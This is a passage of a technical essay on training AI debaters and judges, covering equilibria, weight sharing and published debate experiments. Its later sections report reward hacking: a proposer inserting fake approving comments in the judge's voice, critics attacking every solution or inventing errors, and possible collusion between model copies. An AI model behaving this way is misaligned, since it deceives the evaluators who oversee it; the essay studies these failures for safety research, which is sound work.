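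Debaters can keep up if the judge changes slowly enough. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, analyze optimistic gradient descent, in which each player assumes that its next payoffs will resemble its last ones. Let the gap be the most that either debater could gain by a best reply under the current judge. They prove that

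average of gap² ≤ C · (1 + equilibrium drift + payoff drift) / T,

where C is a constant, equilibrium drift is the total distance the equilibria move, and payoff drift is the sum of the squared changes in the payoff table.

If a developer updates the judge every m debates and the updates don't get smaller over time, total drift over T debates grows in proportion to T/m, and the upper bound on the typical gap levels off at a multiple of 1/√m. Updating the judge a hundredth as often makes this bound ten times smaller, but not zero. If the updates shrink fast enough that total drift grows more slowly than T, the gap approaches zero in almost all debates.

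A small update to the judge can move an exact equilibrium a long way. If one argument wins 50.1% of the time and another 50%, an update that swaps these figures reverses the best choice, but a debater that keeps its old choice lowers its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore measure drift using near-equilibria, which would hardly move in this example. They also show that the payoff drift term disappears if the sum of squared changes in the payoffs is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of squared changes in the players' strategies. A judge that changes only when the debaters do could meet this condition, though the equilibrium drift term would remain.

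Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient updates also track the current equilibrium if its movement per round shrinks to zero and each player's payoff curves strongly enough in its own strategy. The effects of earlier movements then fade geometrically. If the error shrinks by 10% per round, for example, about 0.5% of the effect of a sudden change remains after 50 rounds. A KL penalty provides this curvature when each debater speaks once. However, the proof also assumes a limit on how fast the gradients change, and the gradient of a KL penalty changes arbitrarily fast as an argument's probability approaches zero.

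A developer might instead rotate among several frozen judges so that the debaters can't specialize in fooling one of them. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that when zero-sum games repeat in a cycle, the players' average strategies may not converge to an equilibrium, even if every game in the cycle has the same equilibrium. With two players and a finite set of actions, their average payoffs do converge to the average equilibrium payoff. The debaters' average win rates could therefore match the equilibrium average while their average strategies are far from equilibrium.

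Like the results for a fixed game, none of these shows that neural networks would keep up.

### Influencing the next judge

Developers usually update a judge on transcripts that the debaters produced, which lets a debater influence the next judge. Suppose debater A has a 0.6 chance of winning the current debate if it argues normally. It could instead argue in a way that makes the next judge more receptive to its favourite kind of claim. This would lower its chance in the current debate to 0.5 but raise its chance in the next one from 0.5 to 0.65. If A values the next debate δ times as much as the current one, it will make this sacrifice when 0.15δ > 0.1, or δ > 2/3.

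Updating the judge less often doesn't necessarily weaken this incentive. If the developer updates it every m debates, each debate has about 1/m as much influence on the next judge, but that judge then decides m debates. For a debater that values all later debates equally, the two effects cancel.

If both debaters value later debates equally, the whole sequence is still constant-sum, and B has as much reason to push the judge the other way. If they value the next debate differently, by δ_A and δ_B, their payoffs over two debates add up to

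1 + δ_B + (δ_A − δ_B) · v₂,

where v₂ is A's probability of winning the second debate. This sum varies, so both debaters can gain from a trade in which the one who cares less about the future wins now and the other gets a more favourable judge.

Myopic training, which rewards a debater for each verdict separately, gives it no such incentive, because a 0.6 chance of winning the current debate is better than a 0.5 chance. The debater still influences the judge, but only as a side effect.

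The training setup can restore the incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they face later. In one example, a learner can make its second target easier to predict by giving a high prediction for the first. Population-based training, which trains several copies of a model and replaces the worst performers with variants of the best, can lead learners to exploit such opportunities often. If a developer trained several copies of a debater, each with its own judge, selection by win rate would favour copies that had made their judges easier to persuade. This could happen even if each update depended only on the current verdict.

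### A judge that learns at every step

A judge that a developer trains at every step to reduce its own loss L is effectively a third player with payoff −L. The three payoffs add up to

v + (1 − v) − L = 1 − L,

which varies with the judge's loss. Rescaling the judge's payoff to keep the total constant wouldn't restore the earlier guarantees, because von Neumann's minimax theorem covers only two players. The debaters' game has a single value for any given judge, but the three-player game can have several equilibria that give the debaters different payoffs. Low regret for all three players guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

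Suppose a judge estimates the probability that a proposer's claim is true. The proposer's reward is this estimate, and the judge's loss is low when the estimate matches the truth. The judge can't yet tell true claims from false ones, so it accepts either all of them or none.

| | Judge always believes | Judge always disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer always claims truly | proposer gets 1, judge loses 0 | proposer gets 0, judge loses 1 |
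| Proposer always claims falsely | proposer gets 1, judge loses 1 | proposer gets 0, judge loses 0 |

It is an equilibrium for the proposer to always make true claims and the judge to always believe them, but also for the proposer to always make false claims and the judge to always disbelieve them. The judge has zero loss in both, and the proposer can't gain by changing its claims because the judge treats them all alike. A falling judge loss therefore doesn't show that the proposer is becoming more truthful. In an image experiment with this kind of judge, the loss fell while the accuracy of the proposer's answers dropped to chance.

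Adding a critic whose reward is 1 minus the judge's estimate doesn't remove either equilibrium, because the judge ignores the critic too. The proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0 in the truthful equilibrium, and the payoffs are reversed in the false one. Payoffs couldn't differ between equilibria if the judge were frozen, because the proposer and critic would then be playing a two-player constant-sum game, in which each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

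Matters improve if the judge can partly tell true claims from false ones. Suppose 80% of true claims look sound to it, compared with 30% of false ones. If a fraction p of all claims are true, a judge that has fully adapted to the proposer gives these estimates:

after a claim that looks sound: 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)]

after a claim that looks unsound: 0.2p / [0.2p + 0.7(1 − p)].

A true claim is 50 percentage points more likely to look sound than a false one, so the proposer gains half the difference between the two estimates by telling the truth.

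| Share of claims that are true | Proposer's gain from a true claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

The gain is always positive but becomes tiny when nearly all claims are false or nearly all are true. Suppose true answers are harder to find, which reduces the proposer's payoff by 0.05 per true claim. A proposer that starts with fewer than about 5% true claims will drift towards making only false ones. If it starts above 5%, it will settle at about 96% true claims, where the judge has so little reason for doubt that occasional false claims are worthwhile.

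A critic can help by making flaws easier to see. Suppose that, after its objections, 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones looked sound. For the proposer to end up making only false claims, fewer than 1% of its claims would have to be true at the start.

The critic still has a reason to attack true claims. But if it attacks every claim in the same way, a judge that is still being trained on correct labels, unlike a frozen one, can learn that these attacks carry no information.

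### Simultaneous learning and leading judges

The possible equilibria depend partly on whether the judge and the debaters adapt to each other simultaneously or one side commits first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this for a single prover, who always argues for "yes", and a verifier, who tries to answer correctly. The goal is a reliable protocol, in which the verifier accepts good proofs of true claims and no prover can make it accept a false claim.

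- If both choose their strategies simultaneously, every reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but the verifier ignoring the prover can be one too. The prover then has no reason to send proofs that the verifier won't check, and the verifier has no reason to check messages that prove nothing.
- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the correct answer.
- If the verifier commits first and sees the question only afterwards, every equilibrium is a reliable protocol.

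The last result assumes that the verifier can carry out some reliable protocol and that the strategies are restricted. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the result can fail without these restrictions. They also prove a more general version for conversations with several turns, in which training minimizes the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error.

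A debate with a leading judge works similarly. For each judge j, the debaters train until they reach an equilibrium, x\*(j) and y\*(j). The judge then minimizes

F(j) = L(x\*(j), y\*(j), j),

which is a function of j alone. If the debaters have several equilibria under the same judge, F also needs a rule for choosing among them. Hammond and Adam-Day assume the one that is worst for the leader. This rules out both equilibria from the example in which the judge couldn't tell claims apart, because a judge that treats all claims alike has to expect whichever claims make it wrong.

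A judge that leads can also keep discounting claims that don't look sound. In the example where making a true claim reduces the proposer's reward by 0.05, suppose the judge gives a probability of 1 to claims that look sound and 0.89 to the others. A true claim then earns the proposer 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 more than a false one, which exceeds the 0.05 reduction, so the proposer always tells the truth. If the judge's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, it averages about 0.02, compared with 0.13 when both sides learn simultaneously and settle at 96% true claims.

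A judge trained at the same time as the debaters can't stay this suspicious. Every claim it sees is true, so each update makes it more trusting, until false claims are rewarded again. This resembles the cycle of honesty and forgetting that worried Irving and colleagues.

Minimizing F by gradient descent can run into the same problem. If the debaters choose exactly from a finite set of options, a small change to the judge usually leaves their choices unchanged, so the trainer can treat the transcripts as fixed when computing the judge's gradient. But F jumps wherever the debaters switch options. In the example, F keeps falling as the judge's probability for unsound-looking claims rises towards 0.9, where the proposer starts to lie and the loss jumps. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so the judge can repeatedly overshoot that point and move back.

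A practical way to approximate a leading judge is to train the debaters much faster than the judge. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a proof that this can converge near a leader-follower equilibrium, provided the judge's update also accounts for how the debaters will respond. Computing this response exactly is infeasible for large models. One substitute is LOLA, in which a player accounts for how its own changes will affect its opponents' next updates, but it may not converge. Debaters trained with LOLA would also have an incentive to shape the next judge.

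### What labels add

If a judge learns from correct labels and debater A has the right answer, reducing the judge's error means raising v, which is also A's payoff. The judge's objective therefore aligns with that of whichever debater is right on each question. If the rules always assign the correct answer to the same debater, that debater and the judge are effectively a team playing against the other debater. The two can still fail to improve if the honest debater gives proofs the judge hasn't learned to check.

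Without outside labels, the judge's objective may have nothing to do with the truth. A judge trained to agree with its own earlier verdicts could achieve zero loss by always siding with whoever spoke first.

A judge trained on human labels learns to predict human opinion. If people accept a flattering but false answer 70% of the time, a judge that predicts them perfectly will give that answer a probability of 0.7. Training on human labels removes errors that only the judge makes, but debaters can still exploit the errors that people make.

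Even perfect labels don't rule out the equilibrium where all claims are false, because a judge that labels every claim false is then always correct. The developer also has to control which claims the judge is trained on. In the example with a cost of 0.05, suppose that 10% of the judge's training data comes from a fixed set of claims, half true and half false, that look just like the proposer's. At least 5% of the training claims are then true and at least 5% are false, whatever the proposer does. A true claim always earns the proposer at least 0.054 more than a false one, so its best strategy is to always tell the truth. This protection disappears if the judge can distinguish the fixed set from the proposer's claims, because it can then treat the two separately.

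Labels can also correct a bias caused by how developers select training data. Hammond and Adam-Day repeatedly fine-tuned language models to check Python programs, using only conversations that had ended in a correct verdict. The verifiers in debate and those working alone both started out rejecting too many programs, and training made this worse. The method discarded every conversation that ended in a wrong rejection, so the verifiers never learned to accept those programs. Hammond and Adam-Day greatly reduced the problem by replacing some of the verifiers' verdicts with the true labels, less often as training went on.

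### Whether to train the judge

The main reason to train the judge is to fix the errors that debaters exploit. A judge trained on correct labels can learn to discount the fake citations in the first example, whereas a frozen judge will keep accepting them. Training also teaches the judge to account for debaters selecting evidence to win. A judge trained only on randomly chosen evidence can be badly overconfident when a debater has picked the most misleading parts.

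Anil and colleagues found a large benefit from adversarial training in a small visual task, where the verifier could see only part of an image and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimized the prover further against it. A verifier trained against an adversarial prover almost never accepted a false claim, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover had no resistance to this optimization.

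Freezing the judge keeps the debaters' game constant-sum and fixed, with no third learner to create extra equilibria or cycles. Developers can test the judge against human judgments before training, and the results remain valid for the same kinds of transcript. Win rates against a fixed opponent are also comparable throughout training, whereas a rise under a changing judge might only mean that the judge has become easier to persuade. The debaters can't shape a frozen judge, because it doesn't learn from them.

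The choice depends largely on the available labels. If developers have reliable labels for questions like those in the debates, the fake-citation problem is a strong reason to train the judge, because better debaters will find more of a frozen judge's errors. Without such labels, training may only replace errors the developers know about with others they haven't measured.

Developers can also combine the two by updating the judge occasionally and freezing it in between. Before adopting each new version, they can repeat Anil and colleagues' test by training the debaters further against the frozen judge. If the judge's accuracy falls, it still has errors that the debaters can exploit. If its accuracy holds, it may still have errors that the extra training didn't expose.

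## One set of weights for both debaters

Training one model to play both debaters leaves the payoffs at v and 1 − v, so the game still passes the sum test. But it can fail the solo test, because an update for one role may also change how the model plays the other.

### The self-play gradient

Let v(θ_A, θ_B) be A's probability of winning when A uses parameters θ_A and B uses θ_B. With weight sharing, both are the same θ. If a trainer added the debaters' payoffs and differentiated the total, the result would be

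d/dθ [v(θ, θ) + 1 − v(θ, θ)] = 0,

so the model would never learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, make the same point about zero-sum games, where the average return over both seats is always zero. Self-play instead trains the model in one role at a time, treats its opponent as a fixed copy, and adds the two gradients:

g_A = ∂v/∂θ_A and g_B = −∂v/∂θ_B, both evaluated at θ_A = θ_B = θ

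update = g_A + g_B.

In practice, the trainer uses A's reward to reinforce or discourage the words the model wrote as A, and B's reward for the words it wrote as B.

This distinction is easy to lose in the notation. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) study safety training in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They write the update as the sum of the gradients of two opposed objectives, each of which depends on the shared policy in both roles. Read literally, that sum is zero, so their formula is correct only if each gradient holds the opponent fixed.

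### When one parameter sets both strategies

Suppose each debater can spend its speech quoting the source text or making its own argument. A quotes with probability a, and B with probability b. Quoting helps A, who has a claim to establish, but hurts B, who needs the space for a rebuttal:

v = 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.2b.

Separate debaters reach a = 1 and b = 0, where A wins with probability 0.7 and neither can gain by deviating.

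Now let a single parameter θ set both a and b. A's gradient is +0.4 and B's is −0.2, so the combined gradient is +0.2 and training ends at θ = 1. A then wins with probability 0.9. B could gain 0.2 by not quoting, but the model can't lower b without also lowering a.

At any θ, A could gain 0.4(1 − θ) by deviating and B could gain 0.2θ. The total is smallest at θ = 1, so no other value of θ would bring the debaters closer to an equilibrium. Self-play has solved a different game, in which each player must choose one number before learning which side it will argue. A player who chooses θ against an opponent who chooses θ′ wins that game with probability ½ + 0.1(θ − θ′), so the best choice is 1.

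The two gradients can also cancel. If v were 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b, the combined gradient would be zero at every θ, so training would never change θ. A shared model that has stopped changing may therefore not have reached an equilibrium.

### Role prompts and capacity

A language model has billions of parameters and a prompt that specifies which debater to play. If it can learn any combination of behaviours for the two prompts, each debater can deviate alone. In the example, a and b would then have separate parameters, and each gradient would act only on its own role.

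If the model can separate the roles only slightly, it may still reach the right equilibrium, but slowly. Suppose

a = θ + 0.1φ and b = θ − 0.1φ,

where φ captures the effect of the role prompt, and training keeps a and b between 0 and 1. Starting from a = b = ½, b first rises to about 0.97, because θ has much more influence than φ. Only after a reaches 1 does b begin to fall. It eventually reaches 0, but this takes about 50 times as long as it would with separate debaters and the same learning rate. A developer who stopped early would find B quoting in nearly every debate.

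Sharing weights is much less of a problem when the debaters' roles are symmetric, meaning that swapping their strategies also swaps their chances of winning. A change that helps the model as A then helps it equally as B, so g_A = g_B. For example, if v = 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.2b, both gradients are +0.2 and the shared model reaches a = b = 1, just as separate debaters would. When such a game has an equilibrium, swapping the debaters' strategies gives another one. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in constant-sum games, so there is also an equilibrium where both debaters play the same strategy.

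In proposer-critic debate, the model needs to be able to both propose and critique, and has to use the right skill for each prompt. Even two debaters with the same task are not fully symmetric if one has the last word or has to defend a false answer.

### Measuring interference between roles

With a small learning rate η, one shared update improves A's chance of winning against an unchanged opponent by about

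η · (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B).

The second term measures interference. When it is negative, training in one role slows progress in the other or reverses it. In the quoting example, the term is −0.08 and |g_B|² is only 0.04, so every update makes B worse at its own task.

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions there because the model has only one parameter. In a large model, they can be nearly perpendicular. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the two gradients in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model playing an attacker and a defender. The cosine is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On harmful requests, it averaged −0.010, compared with a typical size of about 0.003 for unrelated gradients, and it was negative in 66% of conversations.

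If the two roles' gradients are equally large, a cosine of −0.010 slows each role's progress by only 1%. When the reward depended only on the final verdict, the average cosine was −0.057, which would slow progress by about 6%. That reward setup is closer to ordinary debate training than the main measurement's, which also rewarded individual turns.

The conflict came from the opposed rewards. The average cosine was +0.059 when both gradients ignored the rewards and made each role's text more likely. It was +0.001 between the attacker's gradient from one conversation and the defender's from another. A training batch combines many conversations, so much of the conflict may average out. However, these measurements come from a single point, so they don't show how interference would build up over a training run with shared weights.

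### Experiments with shared and separate weights

No published experiment appears to have trained the same debate once with shared weights and once with separate weights. *The Attacker in the Mirror* makes the closest comparison. Its shared-weight models come from Self-RedTeam, the attacker-defender method of Liu and colleagues. For its separate-weight models, the paper froze the original model and gave each role its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added trainable weights. It tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests.

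| Attack success rate | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original 3-billion-parameter model | 18% | 35% |
| Against the original 7-billion-parameter model | 9% | 24% |
| Against the other method's 3-billion-parameter defender | 6% | 17% |
| Against the other method's 7-billion-parameter defender | 6% | 18% |

The results for defenders were mixed. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 23% of the time with the shared 3-billion-parameter model and 12% with separate adapters. At 14 billion parameters, the shared model did slightly better, with attacks succeeding 12% of the time compared with 13% for separate adapters.

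These differences may not come from sharing weights. The shared models updated all their weights, while the separate ones updated only their adapters, and the two methods produced attacks of very different lengths. A run with one adapter for both roles would have been a better control.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) did include such a control, but for two cooperating roles, one that searched for evidence and one that used it to answer questions. It compared one adapter shared by both roles with two separate adapters of half the rank, which keeps the total number of trainable parameters about the same. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other learned, but the separate adapters finished ahead overall. The separate adapters also had learning rates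 tuned for each role, which may explain some of their advantage.

Interference can therefore matter even when the roles' rewards aren't opposed. The shared adapter's early lead also suggests that sharing can help when training is short or the roles have much in common.

### Memory and KL penalties

The main practical reason to share weights is to save memory. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both proposer and critic. They note that the roles may interfere with each other, but that separate weights would double the memory needed.

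Adapters avoid most of this memory use. In *Reflections and Fragments*, each copy of the model takes up 72 GB, while the adapters and the data needed to train them add about 0.5 GB. *Agon* (2026), which trains two competing policies on one frozen model, reports that the second policy adds only about 2% to the parameter count. Debaters with separate adapters still share the frozen model's knowledge and limitations.

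Sharing weights also changes the effect of a KL penalty. In the quoting example, suppose the reference policy quotes half the time and β is 0.1. Separate debaters would settle at a = 0.98 and b = 0.12. A shared parameter would settle at θ = 0.73, because the penalties in the two roles add while the gradients from the verdict partly cancel. With shared weights, raising β for A alone would also change how B argues.

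The credited penalty gives each debater's penalty to its opponent as a bonus. If a trainer puts both debaters' terms into one loss and differentiates it with respect to the shared weights, the penalties and bonuses cancel exactly, and nothing keeps the model close to its reference policy. To avoid this, the trainer has to hold the opponent's divergence fixed when computing each debater's gradient.

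### Separate baselines for each role

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a result was than expected. If A wins 90% of debates, a baseline of 0.5 gives A an average advantage of +0.4 and B an average of −0.4. Training then tends to reinforce whatever the model said as A and discourage whatever it said as B, even when the words made no difference to the verdict.

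*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the resulting gradients as biased. But as Li and colleagues explain, a baseline that doesn't depend on the model's actions leaves the average gradient unchanged and affects only the noise. Using the correct baseline for each role, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, reduces the average squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.09.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, introduced role-conditioned advantage estimation to do this automatically. They trained single models to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. For each game and role, they kept a running average of the returns:

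new baseline = 0.95 · old baseline + 0.05 · latest return.

Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. With them, its reasoning stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters. The run without them used plain policy-gradient training on the raw returns, with no baseline of any kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from giving each role a separate baseline. SPIRAL also used no KL penalty, and adding one might have limited the collapse.

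In debate, the expected reward also depends on the question, and a training run may see each question only a few times. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem with hundreds of game variants. Their baseline combines the average return from other plays of the same game and role with a prediction based on the rest of the training data. For example, if a proposer won all four other debates on a question, for an average return of 1, but the prediction was 0.6, weighting the two equally would give a baseline of 0.8. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these games with their method scored higher on reasoning benchmarks than one trained with SPIRAL's.

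### Coordination between identical copies

Two copies of a model might also be able to coordinate without communicating. If each can predict what the other will do, a critic might ignore a flaw because it expects its copy to do the same when they swap roles.

Like other forms of collusion, this can benefit the model only if the sum of the payoffs varies or the model has goals beyond its training reward.

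Even when there is something to gain, ordinary self-play doesn't reinforce coordination just because the debaters are copies. In the earlier accommodate-or-challenge game, both debaters receive an extra λ if neither challenges the other. Let p be the probability that the shared model accommodates. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, a debater's payoff changes with its own probability of accommodating at a rate of

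λp − 0.3.

This is negative whenever λ is below 0.3, so the shared model learns to challenge, just as separate debaters would. If both copies changed together, each would instead expect

0.5 + λp²,

which increases with p for any positive λ. Even a shared reward of 0.01 would then favour accommodation.

A trainer could accidentally cause this by rewarding both debaters' words according to their total payoff. Selecting whole models by their average reward across both roles, as a developer might in population-based training, would have a similar effect. If the payoffs were v and 1 − v, neither method would favour accommodation, because the average is always ½.

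A model with goals of its own might still choose to hold back an objection when debating a copy of itself. Ordinary self-play would discourage this if the critic sometimes raised the objection and won more often when it did. But if the critic never raised it, training would have no examples of the objection to reinforce.

Shared blind spots can look like coordination. A model that makes a mistake as a proposer may fail to notice it as a critic, even if it is trying to win. *Agon* aims for two policies that are equally strong but have different blind spots, though it treats this difference as a hypothesis and does not measure it.

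There is little evidence that models with shared weights coordinate. *The Attacker in the Mirror* suggests that weight sharing can lead to implicit collusion, because failed attacks become less likely and so the model stops testing its own defences. But a separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. The shared models' weaker attacks could be due to interference or differences in fine-tuning.

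Debate training by Kenton and colleagues provides some evidence against coordination. Their critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, even though its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. If the copies had been learning to challenge each other less, concessions should have become more common. This doesn't rule out subtler forms of coordination, which the experiment was not designed to detect.

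A more direct test would be to freeze the shared model as proposer and train a separate critic against it. If the new critic won much more often than the shared one, the shared critic had been missing or withholding useful objections. To tell which, developers could give the shared critic the same flawed answers in separate trials, attributing them to a copy of itself in some and to a different model in others. A critic that was deliberately protecting its copy should object less often when told the answers came from the copy, whereas a blind spot should affect both cases equally.

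## Debate training against a frozen judge

Most published experiments that train models to debate have used a frozen judge. Some critics learned to win by misleading the judge, even when the verdict rewards were fully opposed. The experiments offer little direct evidence on general-sum payoffs, because the researchers mostly wanted to know whether debate training works.

### Training on reading comprehension

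Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained Claude for debates with one speech per side, but found no significant improvement in judge accuracy.

Both debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model that is small by current standards. Each question was about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They gave their opening speeches simultaneously, quoting the story as evidence, and then each gave a second speech after seeing the other's first.

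The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts with verdicts from human judges, then froze it, so it never learned from the debaters it was judging. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, so the two rewards summed to 1.

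Arnesen and colleagues first trained a model to imitate speeches by humans and GPT-4, then had it debate a copy of itself, so one set of weights played both sides. At each of its turns, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the judge's verdicts showed which had worked better. The modified DPO method described earlier turned these comparisons into training targets. The researchers ran this process twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches and retraining the imitation model on all the pairs collected so far.

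They set the KL coefficient β to 0.5, but this is a weaker constraint than it seems, because their method also multiplies the judge's confidence by γ = 7. Let C(a) and C(b) be the judge's expected confidence after speeches a and b. The main part of the loss is lowest when

0.5 · log{[π(a)/π_ref(a)] / [π(b)/π_ref(b)]} = 7 · [C(a) − C(b)].

If speech a leads to 10 percentage points more judge confidence than speech b, the probability of a relative to b should therefore rise by a factor of e^1.4, or about 4. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.5/7, or about 0.07, would have the same effect on a debater whose payoff is the judge's confidence. Arnesen and colleagues also added a small supervised loss, with a weight of 0.005, to make the better speech in each pair more likely. Neither term changes the verdict rewards. The scores for opening speeches counted only the verdicts, so no debater could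 gain by increasing its opponent's penalty.

Training raised the debaters' estimated win rate against an average version of the model from 31% to 67%, and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Their win rates under the fine-tuned judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under GPT-4o, which had no such fine-tuning. This suggests that they hadn't just learned to exploit one judge. For consultants trained without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51, and training them did not make the judge more accurate.

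However, the judge seems to have benefited mainly from comparing the evidence for both answers, and little from debaters refuting each other. Averaged over all versions of the models, the judge was right in 77% of debates, and 75% of the time when it instead read arguments for both answers by consultants who couldn't see each other's speeches. It was also just as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for refutation.

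The debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend, so the experiment also couldn't show whether debate training makes a model answer questions correctly. Later experiments have tested this with proposer-critic debate.

### Critics that attack every solution

In 2026, two experiments used proposer-critic debate to train models on mathematics problems. The smaller one trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as a frozen judge. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. The long version added a chance for the proposer to rebut the critique, followed by a final reply from the critic. Debaters could write at most 768 tokens per turn. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the larger experiment, think this limit was needed to handicap a model that could already solve most of the problems.

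The judge chose among three verdicts. The researchers describe the rewards as zero-sum but don't list the reward for each verdict. If a win paid 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs for the third verdict would also have to add up to 1 for that description to hold, as with a draw. They mention no penalty for KL divergence, length or format. The proposer and critic trained at the same time through self-play, with eight debates on each question and a separate baseline for each role.

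The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the 8B judge, debate did better than training the proposer alone against the judge, but worse than rewarding it directly for correct answers. When Qwen3 itself was the judge, the methods differed little. The researchers reported only one run of each, so the ranking is uncertain.

In the long debates, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It sometimes agreed at first that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

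The proposer could still improve because it only needed the judge to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 86% of the time. If the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 20% and 5%, its verdicts are right only 35% of the time. But the proposer's expected reward is still 0.15 higher for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

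The researchers blamed the game for rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and for letting the critic speak last. They suggested having both debaters make their final statements at the same time, which would leave the rewards opposed. They also suggested penalizing the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The sum of the rewards would then vary unless the proposer gained what the critic lost, but that would give the proposer a reason to call every critique spurious.

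### The Gemini experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge solved about 66% of them on its own. The trained model started slightly below that but soon surpassed it.

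The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

Two kinds of penalty could make the sum of the rewards vary. Critiques and rebuttals had a word limit, and a debater who exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. A debater who didn't put its private reasoning in the required format received −1 in place of its whole reward. A proposer who gave no properly marked final answer also received a negative reward. If the proposer broke the format in the example above and the critic's reward stayed the same, their rewards would be −1 and 0.25.

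The format penalties should be harmless, because debaters can always follow the format rules. The word-limit penalty has the same effect as a hard limit if the penalty for each extra word is larger than any reward that word could gain. Kenton and colleagues do not report the size of this penalty. They used a proprietary training algorithm and do not mention a KL penalty.

Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both roles. For each problem, they picked a turn at random, generated everything before it once, and sampled several alternatives for that turn. They then continued the debate from each alternative to a verdict, and only the words in the chosen turn contributed to the update. This treats the opponent as fixed, as ordinary self-play requires. To keep training stable, they used a quarter of the learning rate they had used to train the proposer alone.

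| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the peak for the proposer trained alone. They acknowledge that this probability is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also compared only three runs without a critic with four debate runs, which differed from one another in word limits or prompts.

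The difference after the peak was more important. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its most common method was to add comments approving the solution, written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

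With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This is useful because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The win rate can stay steady while both debaters improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues checked for learning by pairing proposers and critics saved at nearby points in training. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear signs of cycling.

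This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because all the opponents came from the same training run. A new critic trained against the final proposer might still find a much better strategy.

Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards mattered more than instructions. When they told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy, because correct answers were easier to defend. But when they told a critic to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, because this worked on that judge and so was rewarded.

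### Keeping the critic from dominating

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

In the Qwen3 experiment, by contrast, accuracy kept rising even though the critic misled the judge. The results may differ because the Gemini critic won so often that the proposer had nothing left to learn from. If the judge accepts 1% of solutions whether they are right or wrong, a correct solution earns no more reward than a wrong one.

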